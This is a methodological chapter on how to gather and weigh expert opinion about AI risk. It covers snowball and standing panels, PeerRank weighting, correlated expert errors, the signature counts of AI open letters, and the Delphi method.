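In snowball recruitment, the organiser starts with a few known experts, asks them to name others, then invites those people and asks them for more names. This works where no list of experts exists, and it can reach company researchers who don't publish. Field and colleagues found some of their interviewees this way, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used the method for their survey of security practitioners.

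The first few names have a lasting effect on who ends up on the panel. Suppose a field divides evenly into two camps, and an organiser starts with ten people from one of them. Each person names two new people, and nine in ten of those names come from the nominator's own camp. The first wave of nominees is 90% from the starting camp, the second 82% and the third 76%. The panel then has 150 people, including the original ten, and 81% of them are from the starting camp. If the organiser had started with ten people from the other camp, that camp would have had the 81% majority.

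Asking for names of people who might disagree, as Field and colleagues did, helps counter this drift. An organiser can also start with names from both camps and record who nominated whom, so readers can see how much of the panel came through each starting name.

Keeping only the people with the most nominations makes a panel less representative. If 60 researchers belong to one camp and 40 to another, and everyone names the five leading figures in their own camp, the larger camp's five get 60 nominations each and the smaller camp's five get 40. A panel of the five most nominated people would then come entirely from the larger camp.

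### Standing panels of eminent people

An organiser can pick people whose standing is already obvious, rather than collect nominations. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, runs well-known panels of this kind. According to its *US Economic Experts Panel*, the Center regularly polls more than 80 economists in the US and Europe. Its *Finance Panel* describes a separate group of more than 40 finance professors. Members say how far they agree with a statement and can add comments.

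A fixed panel has advantages over an open survey. Everyone knows how many people the organisers asked, so non-responses are easy to count, and a shift in results between two polls is less likely to come from a change in who replied. But the people who chose the panel's members influenced every later result.

Experts are eminent in a particular subject, and a headline can obscure which one. In September 2026 the Clark Center polled its finance panel about AI. The Center's article introducing the poll, *AI Risks* (2026), opens with the public debate over whether AI might wipe out humanity, then turns to overvalued shares and AI companies that finance one another. The poll was about these financial risks. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* reports that the Center asked whether the money riding on AI puts the broader economy at risk, and whether the way it flows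 within the industry adds to the danger. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed with the first statement but considered the balance of risk and return extremely favourable, so panelists who agreed were not necessarily worried. Finance professors are a sensible group to ask about this, but a headline saying that top economists see "AI risk" would misrepresent their answers, which concerned the economy.

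The Center also publishes results weighted by how confident each expert is. In a poll by the Clark Center (2025), 61% of the panel agreed that financial firms other than banks pose a substantial threat to financial stability. Weighted by confidence, the figure was 81%. The whole rise comes from a change of denominator, not from greater agreement among the most confident experts. The first percentage is a share of the whole panel, including the 24% who evidently gave no answer or had no opinion, and the second leaves them out. The published percentages fit a panel of 41, of whom 31 chose a point on the scale and 25 agreed. Twenty-five out of 31 is 81% without any weighting, so the weighting had almost no effect.

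Confidence weighting is harder to interpret when many respondents are uncertain. The Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll on whether an AI productivity boom would substantially lower the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain. An economist who is sure that nobody can know the answer adds much more to that figure than one who knows little about the question.

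A panel of eminent people is more informative when other groups answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 people with very accurate forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Readers can then check whether the economists' forecasts differ from those of the other groups, and decide how much weight to give the economists' standing.

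### Ranking applicants and voting on their arguments

SciPinion, a company that runs scientific review panels, chooses their members by formula. *Use of a 3-Round Modified Delphi Process to Support Rapid Peer Review*, by Hays, Carneal and Kirman, describes a trial that the company ran and paid for in 2025. SciPinion announced a review to its community of more than 32,000 registered scientists, and 152 of them applied within 24 hours. Software then picked five based on their years of experience, publications and counts of keywords relevant to the manuscript. The five averaged 37 years of experience and 416 publications.

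These measures still depend on peer opinion, since editors and referees decide what gets published, but friendships influence them less. They would suit AI badly, because a researcher with 37 years of experience in 2025 started in the late 1980s, long before most current methods existed. Counting keywords would also favour people who have written a lot about a danger over those who think it too unlikely to write about.

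SciPinion's *Building Trust Through Engineered Objectivity* argues against balancing a panel between opposing views, because if 95% of experts agree, a panel split 50–50 misrepresents them. The argument is good, but the company also says that its findings reflect the actual distribution of expert opinion, which its procedure cannot guarantee. It once chose 14 people from 1,491 applicants. The applicants had volunteered, and its formula then favoured those with the strongest records, so neither step was designed to match the opinions of the field.

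SciPinion also reports that two separate panels gave similar answers to 18 questions. This is useful evidence that the procedure is consistent but weak evidence that it is unbiased, because two panels chosen by the same formula from the same kind of volunteers will tend to share the same biases.

SciPinion's panellists, who appear only as "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on, can vote on each other's contributions in the second round. Hiding their names directs votes towards arguments and away from reputations, but it doesn't stop people from preferring arguments for what they already believe. If 10 of 14 panellists hold a view and everyone votes for their own side, a weak argument for that view gets 10 votes and the best argument against it gets four.

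### Giving highly rated experts more say in the ratings

Votes from people who know the subject should arguably count for more than other votes. But if votes also decide who knows the subject, the definition is circular. *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (Walsh, 2014) handles this circularity by repeating the calculation until the answers stop changing. Walsh designed the method for students grading one another's exams and scientists reviewing one another's grant applications. It resembles PageRank, which ranks a web page by the rank of the pages linking to it.

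Each round updates everyone's grade as follows:

new Xᵢ = (1 − α) × Xᵢ + α × (X₁Aᵢ₁ + X₂Aᵢ₂ + … + XₘAᵢₘ) / (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ)

Here m is the number of people, and Aᵢⱼ is the grade, from 0 to 1, that person j gives person i. Xᵢ is person i's current grade, which starts as the plain average of the grades they received. The fraction averages those same grades again, weighting each rater by their own current grade. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far grades move in each round. It affects only the speed, because it cancels out once the grades stop changing. The final grades are an eigenvector of the matrix of grades, so multiplying the matrix by them gives the same list multiplied by their sum.

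Suppose group A has six members and group B has four. Everyone scores each member of their own group, including themselves, 0.9 and each member of the other group 0.1. A's members start with an average grade of (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 10, or 0.58, and B's members start with 0.42. Using these grades as weights gives A 67% of the total weight. A's ratings therefore count for more in the next round, which raises A's grades again. With α close to 1, A's share rises from 67% to 73%, then 76%, and settles at about 83%, with grades of 0.76 for A's members and 0.24 for B's.

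The increase is smaller if each rater has a fixed total to distribute, which is how PageRank treats links. A member of A gives 93% of that total to A and 7% to B. A member of B gives 86% to B and 14% to A, because B has fewer members to rate and more outsiders. The weights stop changing when A has 67% of the total weight, because the amount passing from A to B then equals the amount passing back.

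Now suppose A's members put the chance of some catastrophe at 20% and B's members put it at 2%.

| Weighting | A's share of the weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | 60% | 12.8% |
| Recursive, with a fixed total for each rater | 67% | 14.1% |
| Recursive, with no fixed total (PeerRank) | 83% | 16.9% |

Everyone in this example is equally knowledgeable, and the two groups behave identically. A gains weight only because it is larger and the members of each group rate their own group highly. If everyone scored the other group 0.5 instead of 0.1, PeerRank would give A only 64%, so the method distorts the weights most when two communities have little respect for each other.

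It also lets the larger group remove the smaller group's influence. If A's members lower their scores for B from 0.1 to 0, B's share of the weight falls from 17% to zero. If B's members do the same to A, A's share drops by only about one percentage point. Excluding self-ratings as a safeguard slightly increases A's share in this example, from 83% to about 86%, because each member of B loses one of only four favourable ratings, while each member of A loses one of six.

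To encourage accurate rating, Walsh also proposes a version with a bonus for people whose ratings of others are close to the final grades. In the two-group example, if the bonus counts as much as the original term, A's members score 0.86 for accuracy and B's members score 0.34. Both groups rate in the same way, but A's members appear more accurate because the final grades mostly follow their opinions.

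Walsh gives an example in which the basic method does expose bad raters. Good raters give each other 1 and bad raters 0, while bad raters give everyone 1. The bad raters' grades then fall to 0, but only if they do not outnumber the good raters. With six bad raters and four good ones, the bad raters' grades settle at one-third, and they keep a third of the total weight. Walsh acknowledges that the method favours consensus and best suits subjects with objective answers.

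### Whether respected experts are more accurate

Even a ranking free of group loyalty would help only if respected experts made better judgements. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in life sciences such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, they privately scored themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions in their field. They then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the organisers could check. Most discussed the group's answers, and everyone answered again.

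The participants largely agreed about who would do well. Within each workshop, people's scores for themselves correlated with the average score from their peers at 0.68 to 0.94, even where most of them had never met and had introduced themselves in about a minute. Peers gave higher scores to people with more years of experience, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.84.

Those scores were only weakly related to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's average distance from the correct answers, so a negative correlation means that more respected experts came closer. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. Weighted by workshop size, they averaged about −0.18 in both rounds, so reputation accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy.

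The study was too small to show that reputation is worthless. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.444 in either direction to be significant, and one workshop of that size had a correlation of −0.441 after discussion. Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy only roughly, so luck would hide part of any real link. "Weakly related" is a fair summary, and a weak relationship is enough to undermine any scheme that gives one expert several times the weight of another on reputation alone.

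Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average did about as well as, or better than, the most respected person, although in one workshop that person did slightly better. The comparison favors the groups a little, because it uses their averages from after discussion but the respected person's answers from before it.

Reputation is probably an even weaker guide for AI forecasts, because a researcher can become famous for building AI systems without ever having had a long-range forecast checked.

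Asking experts to rate themselves is not an obvious improvement. In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked 70 undergraduates to put lists in order, such as cities by population, and to predict the results of an American football season and a television contest. The students rated their knowledge before each task and their confidence after it. On the six general-knowledge tasks, the knowledge ratings had correlations with accuracy of only 0.09 to 0.28, compared with 0.09 to 0.61 for the confidence ratings. This mildly supports the Clark Center's practice of weighting by confidence, though undergraduates ordering public holidays are very different from economists judging policy.

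A third measure did far better without using the correct answers. Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assumes everyone knows the same underlying order, but with different degrees of precision. People whose answers were closer to the group's shared pattern counted as more expert. This measure's correlation with accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.95 on the general-knowledge tasks, 0.72 for the football and 0.40 for the television contest.

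The result is encouraging for methods that compare experts' answers instead of their reputations. But it depends on people's errors scattering around a single truth. If a field has two camps with different answers, the shared pattern will mostly be the larger camp's view, and the model will rate the smaller camp's members as less expert.

The best results for PeerRank rely on a similar assumption. In Walsh's simulations, the version with the accuracy bonus had less than a third of the error of a plain average in groups of 10 to 20. Walsh set each simulated student's chance of marking a question correctly equal to that student's own grade, so the best students were also the best judges by design. The simulated students also made their marking errors independently.

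PeerRank did less well with real graders. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (2024) compared several methods on essays that students in online courses had graded for one another, using teachers' grades as the standard. PeerRank did about as well as an unweighted average, and the version with the bonus did worse. Weights based on the graders' own chapter test results did much better than either. Burgman and colleagues likewise concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people in a group is to test them.

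### Using peers as a filter

Peer opinion is most useful for deciding who should be on a panel. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts generally estimated facts in their own field better than lay people did, so excluding unqualified people should help even if ranking the remaining experts doesn't. Many respondents in Field's survey barely knew the ideas behind arguments about AI risk, and an organiser could ask researchers which of their colleagues have studied those ideas.

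Colleagues also know things that publication counts don't record, such as who checks their work, who changes their mind when the evidence changes, and who did the important part of a project with 50 authors. At AI companies that publish little, colleagues may be the only people who know who understands the newest systems. An organiser can also ask for their opinion on any subject, including those where nobody can write a test with known answers.

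A filter can still exclude a whole camp if its rivals decide who is qualified. Each camp should therefore vouch for its own members, using a standard that the organiser sets in advance. The standard should concern knowledge rather than opinions, for example whether someone can explain the main arguments on both sides.

An organiser who also wants to weight the people who pass can rank them only within their own community, which prevents a large group from voting itself extra influence. The organiser then sets each community's total share of the weight separately and gives reasons for it. In the two-group example, shares proportional to group size would bring the estimate back to 12.8%, while equal shares would give 11%.

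A cap on weights helps when the communities are hard to tell apart. If no expert can have more than 1.5 times the weight of any other, A's share in the example falls from 83% to 69% and the estimate falls from 16.9% to 14.5%. The organiser has to choose the cap before seeing the answers, because changing the cap changes the result.

The organiser should publish the weighted and unweighted results side by side, both calculated from the same people. Readers could then see that the difference between 12.8% and 16.9%, about four percentage points, comes from what the experts think of each other. They would learn even more from seeing the two groups' answers separately, because nobody in the example believes any of the averages and everyone believes either 20% or 2%.

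## Allowing for shared communities and repeated names

Weighting experts equally does not make their answers independent. Averaging improves accuracy because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It does not remove errors that the whole group shares, however many people answer. If fifty researchers have read the same essays, depend on the same few funders and defer to the same senior figures, a mistake in one of those essays can turn up in all fifty answers.

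A survey that only describes opinion should still count all fifty.

### The effective number of independent opinions

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity with the same typical error, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. (In Meng's formula, ρ stood for a different correlation, between people's opinions and whether they respond.) The effective number of independent opinions is how many unrelated experts would give an equally precise average:

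effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors are unrelated, the average of m answers has variance σ²/m. If the errors of n experts have correlation ρ, each pair of experts adds a term, and the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

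Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 59 | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,171 | 1,171 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

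The Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 people, and the website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, reported 1,171 signatures from employees of AI companies. If errors within each group were correlated at 0.3, each group's opinions would count as about three independent ones. The effective number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.3 even a million signatures would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent opinions.

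A few outsiders can therefore add more than many more insiders. Suppose 59 members of one community have answered and ρ is 0.3. Another 1,000 members would raise the effective number from 3.2 to 3.3. Five people from a second community, whose errors correlate at 0.3 with each other but not with the first community's, would raise it to 5.5. To get that benefit, the organiser has to average each community separately and weight the two averages by their effective numbers. Pooling all 64 answers gives only 3.7, because the 59 get most of the weight. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) discusses how much one more expert adds when that expert's errors resemble those of the others.

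Nobody can calculate ρ for a question like human extinction, because measuring errors requires knowing the answer. The spread of answers within a community doesn't reveal ρ either, because a shared error that raises every answer by 20 points leaves the spread unchanged. An organiser can still show the result for several plausible values of ρ, as in the table, or ask people to estimate ρ. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments on judging correlations in which direct estimates varied less than those derived from other kinds of judgement, and averaging estimates from several methods could improve them.

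### Why members of a community agree

Members of a community may agree because they have seen the same evidence, because they defer to one another, or because the community attracts people who already hold the view. Only the shared evidence supports their conclusion, and readers should count it once, however many members agree.

Suppose ten experts each think a safety method is as likely to work as not. They all read about the same experiment, whose result is three times as likely when the method works as when it doesn't. Each expert now gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, that the method works. A reader who treated their opinions as independent evidence would multiply by three ten times and get odds of 59,049 to 1. The correct odds are still 3 to 1, because all ten opinions rest on one experiment.

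Now suppose each expert has also run a small test whose result is 1.2 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Each expert now gives odds of 3.6 to 1, or 78%. Counting the shared experiment once and the ten tests separately gives 3 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 18.6 to 1 (95%). The reader can be more confident than any of the ten experts, but only by knowing which evidence they share. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats this problem mathematically for experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

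Deference gives some people's opinions extra weight in an average. Suppose four researchers would each put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% on their own, but a famous colleague puts it at 40%. Out of respect, the four move halfway towards the colleague and report 22.5%. The five reported answers average 26%, while their independent estimates would have averaged 12%. The colleague is one of five respondents, but their opinion has 60% of the weight in the reported average.

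Deferring can still be sensible, since someone who knows less than a colleague will often make better decisions by taking the colleague's view into account. An organiser can allow for this by asking each respondent for two numbers, one based only on arguments and evidence they have examined themselves and one that also gives weight to what other people think. People who discuss forecasting sometimes call these an "independent impression" and an "all-things-considered view".

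A respondent's overall view better predicts what they will do, but their impressions are better for pooling. The gap between the two shows how much they are deferring to others. The organiser should collect impressions before any discussion or background reading, because people struggle to remember what they thought before hearing from someone they admire. Even honest impressions aren't fully independent if respondents have all read the same essays.

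Selection into a community can produce agreement even if nobody defers to others or learns anything, as in the earlier example of the students who went into AI safety.

### What a signature shows

Open letters are the extreme case of opt-in participation. The organisers publish how many people signed but not how many read the text and declined. Without a response rate, a reader cannot do the calculations that apply to surveys. The list of signatories also leaves out people who reject the letter, whose disagreement a survey could record.

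Signing an open letter also doesn't always mean agreeing with everything in it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole text. The respondents signed mainly because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to be more careful about the speed of AI development.

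Those 37 people were the quarter of those contacted who chose to reply, and signatories with doubts may have been more eager to explain themselves. But their answers still show that readers can't infer a signatory's beliefs from the text. The 37 also had no say in drafting it. FLI had approached researchers personally weeks before publication, so it could have recorded how many declined.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact.

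That list shows that some of the best-informed people in the field take extinction seriously, but not what share of AI researchers agree or how likely the signatories think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign. The press release's headline nonetheless has scientists warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the sentence they signed doesn't make. To its credit, the press release also mentions that Meta's leaders had not signed, since organisers seldom publish anything about who is missing.

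The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) statement of 22 October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch. FLI reported over 15,000 that same day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number at over 50,000. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry, several actors and a number of religious leaders, and FLI invited the public to sign. The growth from 700 to 50,000 therefore shows how far the campaign spread, but is almost no evidence of what AI experts think.

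The institute's press release, by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "experts want to ban it". Some eminent experts do, but it would take a survey to show that most do. Tegmark also says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure apparently includes everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development in FLI's poll. In the same poll, 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. Under the statement itself, the ban would end only after "broad scientific consensus", which a list of signatures could not establish either.

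*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, has a much better-defined group of signatories. They work at leading AI companies and include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter shows that many people inside these companies think the world may need a way to slow down.

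Some readers took the letter as proof of more than that. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of an AI watchdog group, who saw "such strong consensus on this point". But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Both could be right, because the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later.

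In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises this wording because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. That is good campaigning, but it means the number of names partly reflects how mild the text is. Among the OpenAI signatories thezvi quotes, Micah Carroll wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, while another, posting as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping".

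OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff take less risk in signing a text that their employer supports, and some may feel that their managers expect them to sign. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day were anonymous.

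*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a different letter from almost the same time, in which 235 companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, which had already endorsed the call for pacing tools, also signed this letter. The two demands don't strictly conflict, but a journalist could have used either list of signatories to show what "the AI industry" wanted that week.

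### How many employees did not sign

*Pacing the Frontier* has no official denominator, but staff numbers allow a rough estimate. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided each company's launch-day signatures by its LinkedIn employee count. Other headcounts come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) and, for Google DeepMind, Woo (2025).

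| Company | Signatures | LinkedIn count | Share signing | Reported staff | Share signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 5,300 (September 2026) | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4,500 (early 2026) | 7.8% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5,600, DeepMind only (September 2025) | 3.6% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 15,400 | 7.1% |

The LinkedIn figure for OpenAI is probably too high, since it exceeds the 8,000 employees the company hoped to have by the end of 2026. The reported figures for OpenAI and DeepMind are probably too low, because they predate the letter and both companies were growing. Some of Google's signatories worked outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud on akrolsmir's list. Probably 4% to 7% of staff at the three companies had signed by the end of the first day.

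That percentage sets a minimum for support but barely limits the maximum. Nobody knows how many of the others never saw the letter, agreed but kept quiet, or thought it was a bad idea. If 7% signed, support among all staff could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. That range is even wider than the worst-case range for a survey with a 15% response rate, which, unlike the letter, records some people who disagree.

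The estimate would be more useful if it covered only researchers, since the signatories also include recruiters and salespeople. As thezvi points out, a much larger share of the best-known people signed. Almost half the names came from Anthropic, whose staff were three to five times as likely to sign as Google's, depending on the headcount used. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, or the letter may have circulated more widely in a company whose chief executive and several co-founders had signed it.

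### One community in many institutions

Letters list their signatories, so readers can check for repeated names. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 call for a ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and the security researcher Dawn Song signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. Adding up the three lists counts these six people twice. FLI also organised both the pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban.

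Overlap between surveys is harder to measure because most respondents are anonymous, but some links in recruitment and funding are known. Müller and Bostrom surveyed people who had attended their own events, most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one Cambridge fellowship, and several of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism. These links make repeated participants likely but don't show how many there are.

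*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the people concerned about AI's long-term dangers as an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study looks at web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. It also describes funding in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. This money strengthened many of the community's organisations before the exchange went bankrupt.

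According to the study, members of this community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so a panel with one person from each may look diverse and still draw on a single community. The same caution applies to agreement between rival companies. John Schulman, the first name on *Pacing the Frontier*, co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before moving to Thinking Machines. Jan Leike, who signed as an Anthropic employee, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

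Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from referees with no ties to a community, who are more likely to catch an error that all its members share.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of AI doom warnings, argues that a few wealthy donors linked to effective altruism have funded many of the institutes, fellowships and campaigns that warn of extinction. In her view, this makes one movement look like many separate voices. If she is right, errors within that movement could be highly correlated, and each new institute would add little independent evidence.

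Allowing for shared communities and repeated names reduces the number of independent opinions, but it doesn't show that those opinions are wrong. An argument that spread through forums and grants may still be sound, and finding out requires examining it.

Selection effects also apply to sceptics. People who fear AI most may refuse to work at AI companies, and the researchers who do work at them share employers, conferences and investors. If industry researchers agree that the risks are overstated, their agreement should be discounted in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers who focus on present-day harms, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is unusually close-knit.

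Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from communities with different interests. Axios observes that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres once led the campaign for a slowdown, and that co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies increasingly champion it. Those people profit from fast progress, so their support is some evidence that the worry extends beyond people who work on AI risk. It would be stronger evidence if signing had required more sacrifice, but the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down alone. Some of its signatories also already belonged to the safety community.

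### Testing for overlap

The simplest test is to count repeated participants. If one survey has 200 respondents, another has 300 and 80 people answered both, the two together include 420 different people. Organisers of an anonymous survey can ask respondents which other surveys, panels and letters they have taken part in, then publish the totals without identifying anyone.

Asking separate communities the same question gives a rough estimate of ρ. Everyone is estimating the same fact, so any difference between two answers is a difference between their errors. Suppose four communities put the chance of some event at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on average, and the standard deviation within each is 20 points. The variance between the averages is about 167 and the variance within communities is 400. The between-community share of the total is 167 / (167 + 400), or 0.29, which is also the estimated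 correlation between the errors of two members of the same community. Four groups are too few for a precise figure. This method also can't detect an error common to all four, so the groups should differ in as many ways as possible, including their training, funders and countries.

An organiser can also ask respondents where their view came from:

- What first persuaded you, and did you already hold this view when you entered the field?
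- Which evidence have you checked yourself?
- Whose change of mind would make you change yours?

Asking respondents why they believe something helps separate evidence from deference and selection, although people don't always remember their reasons accurately. If 30 of 50 respondents name the same book, a reader can read the book and judge its argument once. If most respondents held the view before they joined the field, their agreement is stronger evidence about who joins the field than about AI.

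Letter organisers could easily collect similar information. They could record how many people they approached and how many refused, and add a second button to the website for people who have read the text and disagree with it. The people who pressed it would still be self-selected, but readers could at least compare the objectors' names and reasons with those of the signatories.

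## Running and judging a Delphi panel

Experts who discuss their judgments lose some of their independence, but they can also correct each other's mistakes. The Delphi method is designed to allow these corrections without the pressures of a meeting, where a famous professor can sway junior colleagues by speaking first. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) lists its four key features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to participants and a statistically calculated group answer.

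People use the Delphi method for different purposes. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that helps a hand-picked group develop a consensus, which then serves as a form of evidence. Khodyakov's own article gives the goal as exploring whether a consensus exists. An organiser who wants to develop agreement has a reason to keep asking until she gets some, while one who is exploring has to be willing to report that there is none.

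### The procedure

1. Before contacting anyone, the organiser writes down who counts as an expert, how much agreement will count as consensus and when the panel will stop.
2. She recruits the panel and records how many people she invited.
3. Each panellist answers alone and gives reasons.
4. The organiser sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
5. Panellists keep or revise their answers, and explain any change.
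6. She repeats the last two steps until the stopping rule applies, then publishes the answers from every round and the number of people who left.

Anonymity protects panellists from being swayed by a famous name and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Feedback spreads information that only some of them have and exposes misunderstandings. For example, someone who put a risk at 40% because they thought the question covered a century will notice that everyone else is near 5% and reread the question.

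The facilitator has a lot of influence over what panellists learn from each other. *The Delphi method*, a section of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, points out that the experts never meet, so the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information. If she quotes the alarming comments in full and sums up the sceptical ones in a line, she can sway the panel without anyone noticing.

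Under a good stopping rule, a panel ends when its answers are stable, whether or not the panellists agree. If 40 panellists answer 2% and 60 answer 15%, and nobody has changed their answer for two rounds, the panel is finished and its result is a disagreement. The organiser has to define consensus before seeing any answers, because answers usually converge whatever the subject. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most cases a wide spread in the first round narrowed in each later round. An organiser who chooses the threshold after seeing the answers can usually find one that the panel meets.

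Some Delphi panels have no rounds. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, predicted that experts would soon type their answers into consoles linked to a computer, which would send back the group's response. Organisers now call a very similar format a real-time Delphi. Glenn, in *invitation to participate in agi global governance real time*, recruited for one in 2023 on a forum for effective altruists. Participants could answer only the questions they felt comfortable with, and return as often as they liked until the end of December. Unless the organiser of such a panel logs every visit, a reader cannot tell whether the group's response changed because participants revised their answers or because different people took part.

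### Agreement without a change of mind

The same confusion can arise in a panel with proper rounds. Suppose 40 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other 60 put it at 15%. Half of the low group then drop out, perhaps because they are tired of a question they consider far-fetched. Everyone else repeats their first answer.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who say 2% | 40 | 20 |
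| Experts who say 15% | 60 | 60 |
| Mean | 9.8% | 11.75% |
| Standard deviation | 6.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Share in the larger camp | 60% | 75% |

The mean has risen and the spread has fallen, and an organiser who had set her threshold at 75% could announce a consensus. She can check whether dropout caused the change by comparing the first and last answers of the people who stayed. Those 80 people also averaged 11.75% in the first round, so their average did not change. She can also count the last answer of everyone who left, which would keep the mean at 9.8%.

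Panellists can also converge by changing their answers for no good reason. If all 100 stay and each moves halfway towards the group's average, the low camp goes to 5.9% and the high camp to 12.4%. The mean is still 9.8%, but the spread has halved even though the panellists have learned only what the others think.

People follow feedback even when it is false. Around 1970, Cyphert and Gant ran a Delphi on the goals of a school of education and falsified the feedback on one item. Panellists first rated the item below average, but rated it well above average after reading that the group had rated it highly. Anonymity does not prevent this, because people can conform to a summary of the group's ratings as well as to a person.

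### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study by the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The headline finding was that experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures against them.

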